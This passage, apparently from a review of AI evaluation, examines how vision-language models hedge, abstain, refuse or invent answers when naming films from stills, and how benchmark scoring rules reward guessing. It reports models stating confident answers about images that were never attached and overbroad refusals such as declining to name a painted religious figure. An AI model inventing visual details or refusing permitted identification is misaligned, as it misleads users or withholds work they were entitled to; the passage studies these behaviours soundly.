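Zhang and colleagues also measured internal uncertainty in four models, using token probabilities for three and agreement among samples for the fourth. In all four, longer answers came with higher uncertainty. Based on a few examples, they suggest that an uncertain model has no strong candidate for its first word, so it starts with something safe, such as a word from the question, and then has to write more to finish the sentence. A model unsure of a film might likewise begin "The image shows" instead of giving a title.

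A hard question can cause both a long answer and a mistake, just as obscure films accounted for the gap between hedged and plain titles in the 100-still example, so these results don't show that writing more makes an answer worse. They also don't show that every long answer is uncertain. Comparing a model's long and short replies to the same still would remove the effect of difficulty. If the short replies are right more often, length helps predict accuracy even when difficulty is held constant.

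Length and hedging also need to be measured separately, because a short reply can be hedged ("Possibly *Mockingjay – Part 2*") and a long one can spend three paragraphs on the lighting and then give a title without hedging. A test could ask for replies of a fixed length and then compare the hedged titles with the unhedged ones.

The prompt has to stay the same too. If some users ask for only the title and others ask the model to explain its reasoning, the second group will get longer replies however certain the model is. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by always asking for concise answers, but that limits how far their result applies to ordinary chat, where a model may write a paragraph about any picture. A long reply suggests uncertainty more strongly when the user asked for only a title.

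In a study that used pictures, Yang and colleagues found that phrases such as "let me recheck" did not consistently lower a model's stated confidence. This finding doesn't show whether answers containing those phrases were more likely to be wrong.

### How readers respond to hedged answers

Kim and colleagues (2024) studied how hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" affect readers' reliance on language models. Yona and colleagues cite the study as evidence that expressing uncertainty in words can reduce over-reliance when people are looking for information. Tao, Yeh and colleagues conclude from the same study and a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee that people adjust their reliance to how confident a model appears.

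Relying less on hedged answers helps only when those answers are the ones likely to be wrong. People may also like hedged replies without making better decisions. In 83% of comparisons in MetaFaith, human annotators preferred replies written under the elaborate prompt to those written under a simple instruction to hedge. The comparison supports the new wording but did not test whether annotators could tell right answers from wrong ones.

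*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each comes from about 25 responses. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be chance, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table could not. "I'm not sure" was by far the most common weakening phrase the paper found in chat models' replies.

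If people treated film titles the same way, those phrases could often mislead them in the 100-still example. Suppose the model introduced its 50 hedged titles with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and the other 50 with "I am certain it's". Readers would reject about 27 of the 28 right titles in the hedged group and accept about 17 of the 18 wrong ones in the other. The wording would change how often they relied on the model's answer by 92 percentage points, although the two groups differed in accuracy by only 8 points.

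## Grading "I don't know", hedged answers and refusals

If a test marks every reply either right or wrong, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong film title, and a model loses nothing by guessing. Most tests of language models work this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth scores replies from 1 to 10, and its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could get a lower mark than a reply that is fair but contains made-up facts.

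### Three grades instead of two

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, added a third grade. Their test, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short factual questions and no pictures. A judge model compares each reply with the answer key and gives it one of these grades:

- *Correct*: the reply contains the full answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- *Incorrect*: the reply contradicts the answer in any way, even with a hedge.
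- *Not attempted*: the reply doesn't give the full answer but doesn't contradict it either.

One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but suggests, however tentatively, that Virgil van Dijk also scored counts as incorrect.

An incomplete answer can get a different grade if the model admits the gap. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the reply "Malia" is graded "incorrect", but a reply that gives Malia and says the model isn't sure of the other name is graded "not attempted". Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two.

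*SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same instructions to 2,025 questions about pictures, roughly a tenth of them on film, television and media. Each of the 18 vision-language models tested left between 5% and 24% of the questions unattempted. WorldVQA also has three grades, but it grades vague answers more harshly.

### What happens to a hedge or a vague answer

The table applies both sets of rules to invented replies about the sewer still from *Mockingjay – Part 2*. A judge model could plausibly grade the last three differently.

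| Reply | SimpleQA's rules | WorldVQA's rules |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "I'm not sure, maybe *Mockingjay – Part 2*." | Correct | Correct |
| "I'm not sure, maybe *The Descent*." | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "One of the *Hunger Games* films." | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| "*Mockingjay – Part 2* or *The Descent*." | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "Creatures attack people in a tunnel." | Not attempted | Not attempted |

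Under both sets of rules, a hedge has no effect on the score. A model that hedges only its wrong titles gets the same score as one that gives the same titles but states them all as fact, although the first is far more useful. Ignoring hedges does close a loophole. If a hedged wrong title counted as "not attempted", a model could begin every reply with "I'm not sure, maybe", keep the credit for its right answers and never be marked wrong.

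The rule for general answers is harder to defend. WorldVQA's judge is told to mark a reply incorrect if it is less specific than the answer key, so "a bird" is as wrong as the name of the wrong bird. Zhou and colleagues adopted the rule to stop models from avoiding the question with safe generalities. It removes the reward for such answers, but also any reason to prefer a true general answer to a false specific one. A model that can see a bird but can't tell the species scores better by naming one at random, because it will occasionally be right.

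The rule grades some replies worse than less informative ones. "One of the *Hunger Games* films" narrows the search to a handful of titles but counts as incorrect, while a description of creatures in a tunnel doesn't help the user identify the film and probably counts as not attempted.

WorldVQA counts a true but general reply, such as "flower" for a particular species, as an error, just as it does an invented name. Its published error rates therefore overstate how often models give false answers.

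Answers more specific than the key, by contrast, count as correct. In the example Zhou and colleagues gave the judge, the key is "high winds" and the model answers that the picture shows a severe storm, most likely a tornado or a powerful hurricane. The answer is marked correct because a tornado is a kind of high wind. But the key doesn't establish that the picture shows a tornado, so the extra detail could be wrong and still get credit. The main test prompted models for as much detail as possible, which encourages such additions.

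Other graders treat vague answers more leniently. *Cortex* (2026), which uses SimpleQA's text questions, instructs its judge to grade replies too vague to make a factual claim as "not attempted" and incomplete answers as incorrect. "One of the *Hunger Games* films" could fit either description. A separate grade for answers that are true but too general would remove this ambiguity and let readers decide how much such answers are worth.

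### Scoring a list of candidates

Neither set of rules gives a model much reason to offer several titles, even when a list would be the most honest reply. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right if it answers *Mockingjay – Part 2*, 30% if it answers *The Descent* and 20% if it answers *I Am Legend*. The table shows its expected score under three simple rules.

| Rule | One title | Two titles | Three titles |
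|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark if any title is right | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| No mark if any title is wrong | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One mark divided by the number of titles | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The first rule rewards the longest possible list and the other two reward a single title, so none of them rewards a list that is just long enough to be useful.

One solution is to ask for a probability with each title and use the multi-option Brier score, which adds up the squared gap between probability and outcome for every film. Stating 50%, 30% and 20% then gives an expected score of 0.62, where lower is better, while claiming certainty about *Mockingjay – Part 2* gives 1.00. A simpler solution is to require exactly three titles from every model, in order, and report how often the first is right and how often any of the three is right. No model can then gain by listing more titles, but the results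 won't show which stills the model was unsure about.

### How often models abstain on WorldVQA

The models in Zhou and colleagues' main test rarely answered "I don't know". These numbers exclude questions about public figures, and the "wrong" column is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Model | Not attempted | Right | Wrong | Correct given attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 24.5% | 59.2% | 29.3% |
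| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 22.2% | 68.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.0% | 20.0% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | 28.0% | 66.6% | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.4% | 36.8% | 59.8% | 38.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.1% | 46.3% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 0.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 23.5% |

On about 3,000 questions, GPT-5.1 abstained roughly 490 times, Gemini 3 Pro about 18 times and Qwen hardly ever, if at all. The models weren't told that they could answer "I don't know", so they might abstain more often if they were.

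Seven in ten of the answers GPT-5.1 gave were wrong, which doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' description of its strategy as answering "only when certain". It abstained on only about 22% of the questions it didn't get right. On SimpleQA, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on about half of such questions, and GPT-4o on fewer than 2%.

It is also unclear how well GPT-5.1 chose which questions to skip. It got 29.3% of the questions it attempted right. If it would have got the same share of the skipped questions right, it was skipping more or less at random, but if it would have got none right, every abstention avoided a mistake. Asking it the skipped questions again and requiring a name would show how many it could get right. The later "ForceAnswer" version of WorldVQA apparently required a name, but the Kimi team's published results from it don't include GPT-5.1.

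### When a guess raises the F-score

SimpleQA and its successors often combine two figures into a single F-score. Suppose a model attempts T of N questions and gets C right. Its accuracy is C/N, and its share of correct answers given attempted is C/T. The F-score is the harmonic mean of these, a kind of average that stays close to the lower figure:

F = 2 × (C/N) × (C/T) / (C/N + C/T) = 2C / (N + T)

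WorldVQA defines F differently in its text, as the harmonic mean of the attempt rate and the share of attempted answers that are correct. For GPT-5.1, these are 83.7% and 29.3%, which would give an F of 43.4%. The published score is 26.7%, which matches the formula above, as do the other models' scores.

Now suppose the model is about to abstain on one more question but could guess, with probability p of being right. Guessing adds one to T and, on average, p to C. It raises the expected F-score when

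2(C + p) / (N + T + 1) > 2C / (N + T)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves p > C / (N + T), which is half the current F-score. So a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is greater than F/2.

Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. The threshold is actually half the model's own F-score, so it is usually well below 50%. On WorldVQA it is about 13% for GPT-5.1, which means that a guess with a one-in-seven chance of being right would still improve that model's score on average. For Gemini 3 Pro it is about 24%. The F-score therefore encourages guessing most in the weakest models.

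For the twenty stills used earlier to illustrate calibration, the model named every film and got ten right, so its F-score was 0.50 and its threshold was 25%. It gave four of those answers at "20%" confidence, and one of the four was right, so their accuracy equalled the threshold. Withholding all four would remove three wrong titles and one right one, leaving nine right out of sixteen attempts. F would stay at 2 × 9 / (20 + 16), or 0.50.

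### Taking points off for wrong titles

A penalty can make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a right title earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong title costs c points. A model with probability p of being right expects to gain p − c(1 − p) from answering. This is more than zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 50% for c = 1, 75% for c = 3 and 90% for c = 9. Unlike the F-score's threshold, these thresholds don't depend on how good the model is.

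The table shows what the model would score on the twenty stills if it withheld its less confident titles.

| Titles given | Right | Wrong | F-score | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | −20 |
| 70% confidence or more | 9 | 7 | 0.50 | 2 | −12 |
| 95% confidence only | 6 | 4 | 0.40 | 2 | −6 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With c = 1, the model scores higher if it drops its answers at "20%". The six at "70%" make no difference, since three are right and three are wrong. With c = 3, a model that answered according to its stated confidence would answer the ten stills at "95%", because 95% is above the threshold of 75%. Only six of those titles are right, so it would lose six points. It would have done better to say "I don't know" twenty times. The penalty therefore lowers an overconfident model's score in a way that accuracy and the F-score don't.

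A penalty for wrong answers can also change which model ranks higher. On WorldVQA, GPT-5.2 has higher accuracy and a higher F-score than GPT-5.1, but with c = 1 it scores −38.6 points per hundred questions against −34.7 for GPT-5.1, which gives fewer wrong answers. The same reversal occurs with text questions on SimpleQA. GPT-4o had more right answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.2% against 28.9%) and a higher F-score, but its score with c = 1 is far lower because it had many more wrong answers (60.8% against 36.1%).

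With a penalty of c = 1 for each wrong answer, every model in the WorldVQA table scores below zero, since none got half of its attempts right. A program that always printed "I don't know" would beat them all. This is partly because Zhou and colleagues removed the easiest pictures. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the models were not told about a penalty. On a hard test, the drawback of such a penalty is that a model can score higher by answering nothing, even if it can name nearly half of the pictures. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and unattempted answers avoids this problem, because readers can then apply whatever penalty suits them.

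The right penalty depends on how much a mistake harms the user. In the earlier example, looking up a film took one minute and relying on a wrong title wasted ten. Compared with an abstention, which leaves the user to look the film up, a right title saves one minute and a wrong one loses nine, so c = 9 and the threshold is 90%. Someone who is only curious and can spot a wrong title immediately would want a much smaller penalty.

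### Telling the model the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This rearranges the previous formula, so the model should answer exactly when its chance of being right is above t. A target of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a target of 0.75, their text gives a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would improve the model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above 67%.

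Their main argument for stating the target is that it makes the test fair. When the penalty is hidden, neither a cautious model nor a bold one can do best at every level of risk. If the instructions state the target, one model can in principle do best at all of them by adjusting how often it answers. Some human exams already work like this. Older versions of the SAT, for example, took marks off for wrong answers and told students so.

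Kalai and colleagues also want existing benchmarks to adopt the targets. They argue that a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

A researcher could also use the targets to test a model without asking it to state its confidence, by showing it the same film stills with targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. The model should name fewer films as the target rises, and more than 90% of the titles it gives at the highest target should be right. If it names the same films every time, it isn't following the instruction. Kalai and colleagues call the property being tested "behavioral calibration".

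*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an earlier attempt to train models on confidence targets stated in the prompt, whose developers reported that the models' behaviour did not change with the target. The paper also objects to training with a single fixed penalty, because that gives the model one attitude to risk, while users' attitudes differ.

A model may also have a threshold of its own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied when GPT-4o abstained on text questions with no stated target. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, measured from corrected token probabilities, was about 77%. It would behave the same way if a wrong answer lost it a little over three points. Yet GPT-4o abstained on only 1% of SimpleQA's questions while getting most of them wrong, so its threshold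 evidently varies with the questions or how the prompt presents the option to abstain.

A more basic difficulty is that a model must estimate its chance of being right before it can compare that chance with a target. Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence for most of WorldVQA's pictures. If it acted on those numbers, a target of 90% would hardly change what it did. The scoring would still expose this problem, but telling a model about a penalty won't by itself improve its estimates.

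Three grades are also too few, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Mistaking *Mockingjay – Part 2* for *Part 1* gets the same grade as mistaking it for *Aftersun*, although a user would recover from the first mistake much faster. A model can also express doubt without saying "I don't know", such as by leaving out a detail or asking a question. Kalai and colleagues argue that three grades, though imperfect, are still better than two. That seems right for film stills, where the most harmful replies are confident titles that the model has no basis for, and where a test can add a grade for near misses if it needs one.

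### Refusals that look like ignorance

A refusal and an honest "I don't know" both count as "not attempted" under all of these rules. WorldVQA's instructions to the judge list "I cannot answer this question" as an example of a model saying that it doesn't know. Grouping them together does little harm for most pictures, but it matters for the roughly 500 questions about public figures, which Zhou and colleagues left out of WorldVQA's totals because of refusals by closed-source models.

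Removing the questions about people affected the ranking. If they had been kept and Gemini 3 Pro had refused all of them, its accuracy would have fallen from 47.4% to about 41%. Kimi K2.5 named people about as well as other things, so it would have stayed at about 47% and taken first place because of a difference in refusal policy.

Scores alone don't show whether a model has a policy of refusing to identify people. In Cheng and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 29.7 on questions about people and emotions, compared with 50.9 overall. The open model InternVL2.5-78B-MPO had a similar gap (26.4 against 46.8). Refusals could explain Claude's lower score, but InternVL may simply have recognised fewer people.

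Developers' published rules differ:

- Anthropic's developer documentation, in an undated copy whose sample code uses a model from June 2024, rules out using Claude to name people in images and warns that it will refuse.
- Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* has a similar rule for its Nova models, which extends to documents and videos.
- OpenAI's usage policies ban facial recognition databases built without consent and real-time biometric identification in public spaces. Neither ban obviously covers naming an actor in a film still.

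Models can be stricter or looser than such rules suggest. In a test on the blog minimaxir (2025), six models responded to a photograph of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5-VL named both correctly. Llama 4 Scout named both in the wrong order, and Mistral Small 3.2 mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg. GPT-4.1 replied only that it couldn't help, and Claude Sonnet 4 said that it could not identify the two people. One photograph is little evidence of how often each model refuses. Claude's reply, "I cannot identify who they are", would be equally natural from a model that didn't recognise them, and only Anthropic's documentation indicates that a rule is the likelier reason.

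Two products from the same company can also behave differently. A reporter for Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that Google Lens often refused to search for faces in video stills and displayed a notice that results for people were limited. Google's AI Mode answered more often but misidentified the news anchor Jorge Ramos as Anderson Cooper. A test that counted only wrong names would rate Lens as more accurate but would not show whether it could have recognised anyone.

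### Actors' faces in a film test

A model can answer "Which film is this?" without naming a person, but most stills show actors, and a model may refuse when it detects a face. In Duarte and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o named the film for 70.4% of the frames from older films that showed key characters, so it refused at most about 30% of them. This suggests that asking for the title avoids many refusals with GPT-4o, though other models may refuse more often.

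Even occasional refusals can distort the results, because faces are often the best clue to a film. Suppose a test has 60 stills with faces and 40 without. A model recognises the film in 42 of the stills with faces and 12 of those without, but refuses to answer for half of the stills with faces, whether or not it recognises the film.

| Stills | Film recognised | Film named | Share named | Correct given attempted |
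|---|---|---|---|---|
| With faces | 42 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 35% | 70% |
| Without faces | 12 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 30% | 30% |

Faces hardly seem to help if we look only at the share named, although they more than double the model's chance of recognising the film. The model also appears to abstain on the stills it knows best, which would make its "I don't know" look worse than useless as a sign of ignorance. The last column gives the true recognition rates only because refusals in this example are unrelated to whether the model recognises the film. If the model refused mainly when the actor was famous, that column would be misleading too.

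Leaving out stills with faces makes the test much harder. GPT-4o's score on older films halved when the key characters weren't in the frame. It would be better to use stills with and without faces from the same films and report the two groups separately. Testers could also tell the model in the prompt that it needn't name anyone in the picture.

Images of masked characters and stills from animated films don't show actors' faces, but models may still refuse to identify them. The *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, a collection of complaints on OpenAI's user forum, includes a report that ChatGPT declined to name the figure in a famous religious painting because it wouldn't identify real people. A single user's report is weak evidence, but it shows how a model might apply a rule about photographs to other kinds of pictures.

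Duarte and colleagues produced that kind of spread in an experiment. They trained the small model Qwen2-VL 7B on frames from *Moana*, with "Copyrighted Content" as the answer instead of the title. It learned to give this reply after about 500 frames, a third of the number it had needed to learn a new film. They then showed it frames from four other films, without key characters in view.

| Film | Share of frames labelled "Copyrighted Content" |
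|---|---|
| *The Lion King* | 62.5% |
| *Frozen* | 45.0% |
| *La La Land* | 5.0% |
| *Baywatch* | 2.0% |

Before the training, the model never gave this label to any of them. It had evidently learned to apply the label to animation in general, not just *Moana*. Its reply is therefore poor evidence that it recognises a film, since it might give the same reply for a cartoon it has never encountered. The reply isn't evidence of ignorance either, because the model may still have information about *Moana* that no longer appears in its answers. Three-way grading would count the reply as "not attempted" whether or not the model recognises the film.

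A test can separate some of these cases by grading refusals separately and following up every reply that contains no title. The follow-up could use yes-or-no questions about the correct film and several similar ones, like Vo and colleagues' recognition check. A model that answers yes only for the correct film probably recognised it and withheld the title. One that answers yes for all of them, or for none, probably didn't recognise the film, although a strict enough rule could also make it refuse the follow-up.

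## Test items that cannot be identified

If every still in a test comes from a film that the model could have learned, abstaining can only lower the model's score under plain accuracy. A penalty for wrong titles changes that, but the test still can't show whether the model distinguishes a difficult still from an impossible one. Measuring this requires unanswerable items, for which the right reply is that the model cannot identify what the image shows.

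Some items are unanswerable for everyone, such as a frame showing only a brick wall. Others are unanswerable only for a particular model, such as a still from a film released after the model's training ended. In the second case, the model should say that it doesn't know the answer rather than that nobody could, because anyone who has seen the film might recognise the still.

| Item | What it tests | How it can go wrong |
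|---|---|---|
| Film released after training ended | Whether the model notices that a film is unfamiliar | Trailers and posters were already online |
| Frame with no distinguishing feature | Whether the model notices that a clear picture holds too little evidence | Some people or models can place the frame after all |
| AI-generated still from no film | Whether the model questions the assumption that there is a film | The image closely copies a real film |
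| Cropped or degraded still | Whether the model notices that evidence has gone | The remaining part still identifies the film |
| Missing image | Whether the answer depends on a picture at all | The text of the question gives the answer away |
| Question with a false premise | Whether the model checks the question against the picture | The wording alone reveals the mistake |

### Recent films and their trailers

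Recent films are the easiest of these items to collect, and the models in Duarte and colleagues' experiment named almost none of the recent films they were shown. But a film's release date is a poor guide to whether a model's training data includes images from it. Studios announce films long before they open, and trailers contain frames from the film. If a model's training data ends in March and a film opens in July, the trailer and posters may well be in the data.

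It is safer to compare the end of the training data with the date of the first trailer, and to leave out any frame that appears in a trailer. A model may still guess a sequel from its returning cast. Choosing films with little advance publicity avoids both problems, but those films tend to be more obscure than the answerable ones, so a model could do well by abstaining on anything that looks cheaply made.

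These items also go out of date, because newer models may have learned to recognise the films. A chatbot that searches the web may find a film's title at once. Testers therefore have to turn search off and replace the films for each generation of models.

### Frames that nobody could place

To show that a frame has no distinguishing feature, testers need a panel of people who know the film. Duarte and colleagues' small human test showed that people who haven't seen a film can hardly ever name it from a frame without its key characters. A panel of people who haven't seen the film would therefore judge nearly all of these frames unanswerable, including many that a fan could identify.

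The panel also has to be fairly large. If 20 people who know the film all fail to name it, the share of such viewers who could name it may still be as high as 14%. With 60 people, the limit falls to about 5%. Panel members might also recognise the scene but forget the title. Asking them to pick the film from a list of similar ones removes this problem. If they choose correctly no more often than chance, the frame probably holds no evidence that people can use.

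A model might recognise a frame that people can't, for example from the exact colours of a scene it learned from the web. Testers can check for this by asking each model about the frame several times. They should then compare how often it names the right film with how often it names that film for other featureless frames, because a model that gives the same famous title for every dark corridor can be right by chance.

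### Stills from no film and other false premises

The question "Which film is this?" has a false premise if the picture is AI-generated and not from any film, like the hospital picture that Grok attributed to several thrillers. A grader should accept either "I don't recognise this" or "this doesn't seem to come from a film" as a good reply.

Image generators learn from real pictures, so an invented still may closely resemble an existing one. Testers can describe a scene to the generator without naming a film or actor, then run a reverse image search on the result. They also need to include real stills of similar scenes, because otherwise a model that calls every picture AI-generated will get full marks.

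A question about a real picture can also contain a false premise, such as asking which *Hunger Games* film a still from *The Descent* comes from. A model that recognises *The Descent* should correct the user, and one that doesn't should at least avoid choosing a *Hunger Games* film. These questions test resistance to a suggestion as well as recognition, so their results shouldn't be pooled with those for questions without a false premise.

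Two tests use images that lack something the rest of the image suggests should be there. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) shows objects without an essential part, such as an aeroplane without engines, and found that current models consistently identified the missing part as present. The 800 images in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) include blank or unreadable text and scenes that strongly suggest an absent object. A film test could similarly use a scene that looks like one from a famous series but shows none of its characters.

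### MM-AQA: making answerable questions unanswerable

Several datasets include unanswerable questions about pictures. VizWiz (2018) collected questions from blind people about photographs they had taken, and some of the photographs didn't show what the person was asking about. In 2024, UNK-VQA altered existing picture questions in five ways, and *Certainly Uncertain* built pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, partly by painting objects out of pictures.

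Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, introduced a larger set of alterations in a test called MM-AQA. Of its 2,079 questions, 553 come from university-level science and engineering exams and 1,526 are about long documents with text, tables and charts. About 45% of the questions are unanswerable. None of the questions involves naming a film, but the method could work for film stills.

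1. *Find what the answer depends on.* A language model or a set of rules classifies each question, for example by whether someone could answer it without the picture.
2. *Remove or spoil that evidence.* The researchers choose from 22 alterations. They mask, crop, darken or blur pictures, hide pages, change numbers, add contradictory captions or rewrite the question.
3. *Check the result with two vision-language models.* If both judge the item unanswerable, it stays. If both can answer it, the researchers try another alteration, and if the two disagree, a person reviews it.
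4. *Check a sample with people.* Three annotators reviewed 200 items from each part and confirmed 98% of the "unanswerable" labels they examined.

The table shows how often three models abstained on the unanswerable questions. The ordinary prompt didn't mention abstaining. The warning told the model to say "I Don't Know" if it was unsure, and claimed that the user would be fined and imprisoned for its mistakes.

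| Model | Exams, ordinary prompt | Exams, warning | Documents, ordinary prompt | Documents, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 17.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 2.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 4.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 37.9% |

Abstention rates were low under the ordinary prompt even though the checking models came from the same family as models in the test. Such models can apparently recognise that a question is unanswerable when asked to check it, but still answer it when only asked the question. Checking also kept the items whose faults these models could detect, so abstention might be even rarer on a less filtered set.

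Stated confidence showed some of the uncertainty that the answers did not. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5 and treated 3 or less as an abstention. When used without the warning, this method raised GPT-5's abstention rate to 39.0% on the unanswerable exam questions and 58.6% on the document questions, about the same as with the warning. They chose the cut-off using the same questions, which makes the result look slightly better than it should.

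Claude's stated confidence was less useful on the exams, where it gave the lowest confidence score to only 14 of the 253 unanswerable questions. Checking for agreement across ten attempts also worked poorly, because more than half of the attempts gave the same answer on about 83% of these questions. Most of its unsupported answers would therefore have looked reliable.

### Absent evidence and degraded evidence

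Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to work around evidence that is degraded or contradictory. The table gives the abstention rates behind this claim, all from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the warning and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Part of the test | Alteration | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | Question rewritten so that the picture can't answer it | 78.5% |
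| Exams | Question given several defensible answers | 45.8% |
| Exams | Picture darkened, blurred or crossed by bars | 43.3% |
| Exams | Picture masked or cropped | 26.2% |
| Documents | Evidence hidden, masked or blurred | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers or tables corrupted | 71.4% |
| Documents | Question moved outside the period covered | 64.8% |
| Documents | Contradictory caption added | 37.6% |

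Their explanation is that a model abstains when the problem is obvious before it tries to answer, as with a missing page or a question about something that doesn't exist. A masked picture comes with a sensible question and some visible fragments, so the model tries to infer the rest. Extremely dark or blurred pictures fall in between because the damage is easy to notice.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers fitted it to the results and didn't vary how obvious the gap was while holding everything else constant. The distinction between absent and degraded evidence is also not clear-cut. The masks covered at least 70% of a picture, yet masked pictures had the fewest abstentions of all the exam items. Blurring counts as degradation in the exams but as removal in the documents. In a separate analysis that used Claude's stated confidence, documents with a blurred figure had the highest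 abstention rate of any alteration, at 96.4%.

The contradictory captions the researchers added may not make the questions unanswerable, because the correct evidence is still in the document. A careful person might trust that evidence over the caption, so Claude's low abstention rate isn't clearly a fault.

Some masked exam questions may also have been answerable from their text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the 1,730 multiple-choice questions of MMMU-Pro without any pictures. MMMU-Pro is a harder exam set related to the one used for MM-AQA. GPT-5.1 still got 829 questions right, or 48%. Madhusudhan and colleagues altered pictures only for questions they had classified as depending on the picture, which should limit the problem but may not remove it.

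A film question has no options and almost no clues in its wording, so this leak matters less for stills. The greater danger is that the altered still remains identifiable. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) randomly deleted parts of the encoded picture before they reached two models' language layers. Deleting apparently three-quarters of the picture lowered accuracy by only about 3% on yes-or-no questions about which objects were present. Naming a film needs finer detail, but a single surviving costume or face could be enough. A human panel should therefore see the altered still as well as the original.

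If the altered still really cannot be identified, it is more like the masked exam pictures than the missing pages. The question makes sense and part of the picture remains, so a model will probably name a film.

### Questions about images that aren't there

A tester can also leave the picture out and ask the question as if it were attached. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test that removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

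The improvement probably overstates how much better GPT-5 became at recognising unanswerable questions in general, because the check resembled its training. OpenAI had removed important content, such as images, from some training tasks and rewarded the model for saying that it couldn't complete them. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of flawed or unanswerable text questions, the share on which the model properly abstained rose only from 44% to 53%.

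The gain also depended on the prompt. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that GPT-5.2 was at first more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed the format instead of abstaining. Duarte and colleagues' instruction to reply with only the movie name could have the same effect, so a test of abstention has to let the model reply with something other than a title.

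Asadi and colleagues measured the same behaviour across a wider range of subjects. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including medicine, geography and art, and gave them to models without the images. One question was what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. They counted a reply as a "mirage" only if it described visual details without any sign of doubt.

The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions testers often add, most models did so 90–100% of the time. Some replies gave number plates or expiry dates. When repeatedly asked to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro described diseases much more often than it reported a normal result or noted that there was no image.

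These rates may differ so much from OpenAI's 9% because the tests were different. Asadi and colleagues ran some models with little or no reasoning, asked about many kinds of image and used their own definition of a mirage. OpenAI tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 on chart questions, after training it on similar cases. The 9% may well be accurate for that test, but it isn't a safe estimate of what happens when someone forgets to attach a film still.

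GPT-5.1 was also more accurate on most kinds of exam question when Asadi and colleagues left out the picture without saying so than when they told it the picture was missing and asked it to guess. They take this as a sign that the model works differently when it behaves as though it has an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) mentions a related hypothesis that models may bypass the picture in the same way even when one is present. If so, a model shown a real film still could sometimes base the title it gives mostly on the surrounding text.

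A test item with its image missing is a useful basic check, but it doesn't test whether a model can tell when a sharp frame contains nothing that identifies the film. A model could detect every missing image and still name a film whenever it is shown a frame of a plain brick wall.

### Seven chatbots and ten news photographs

Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven AI chatbots, two of them versions of ChatGPT, on pictures that people might want to check. It gave them ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked them to say whether each was real and to identify its location, date and source. A fact-checker could find all of this fairly quickly with a reverse image search, so the items were answerable.

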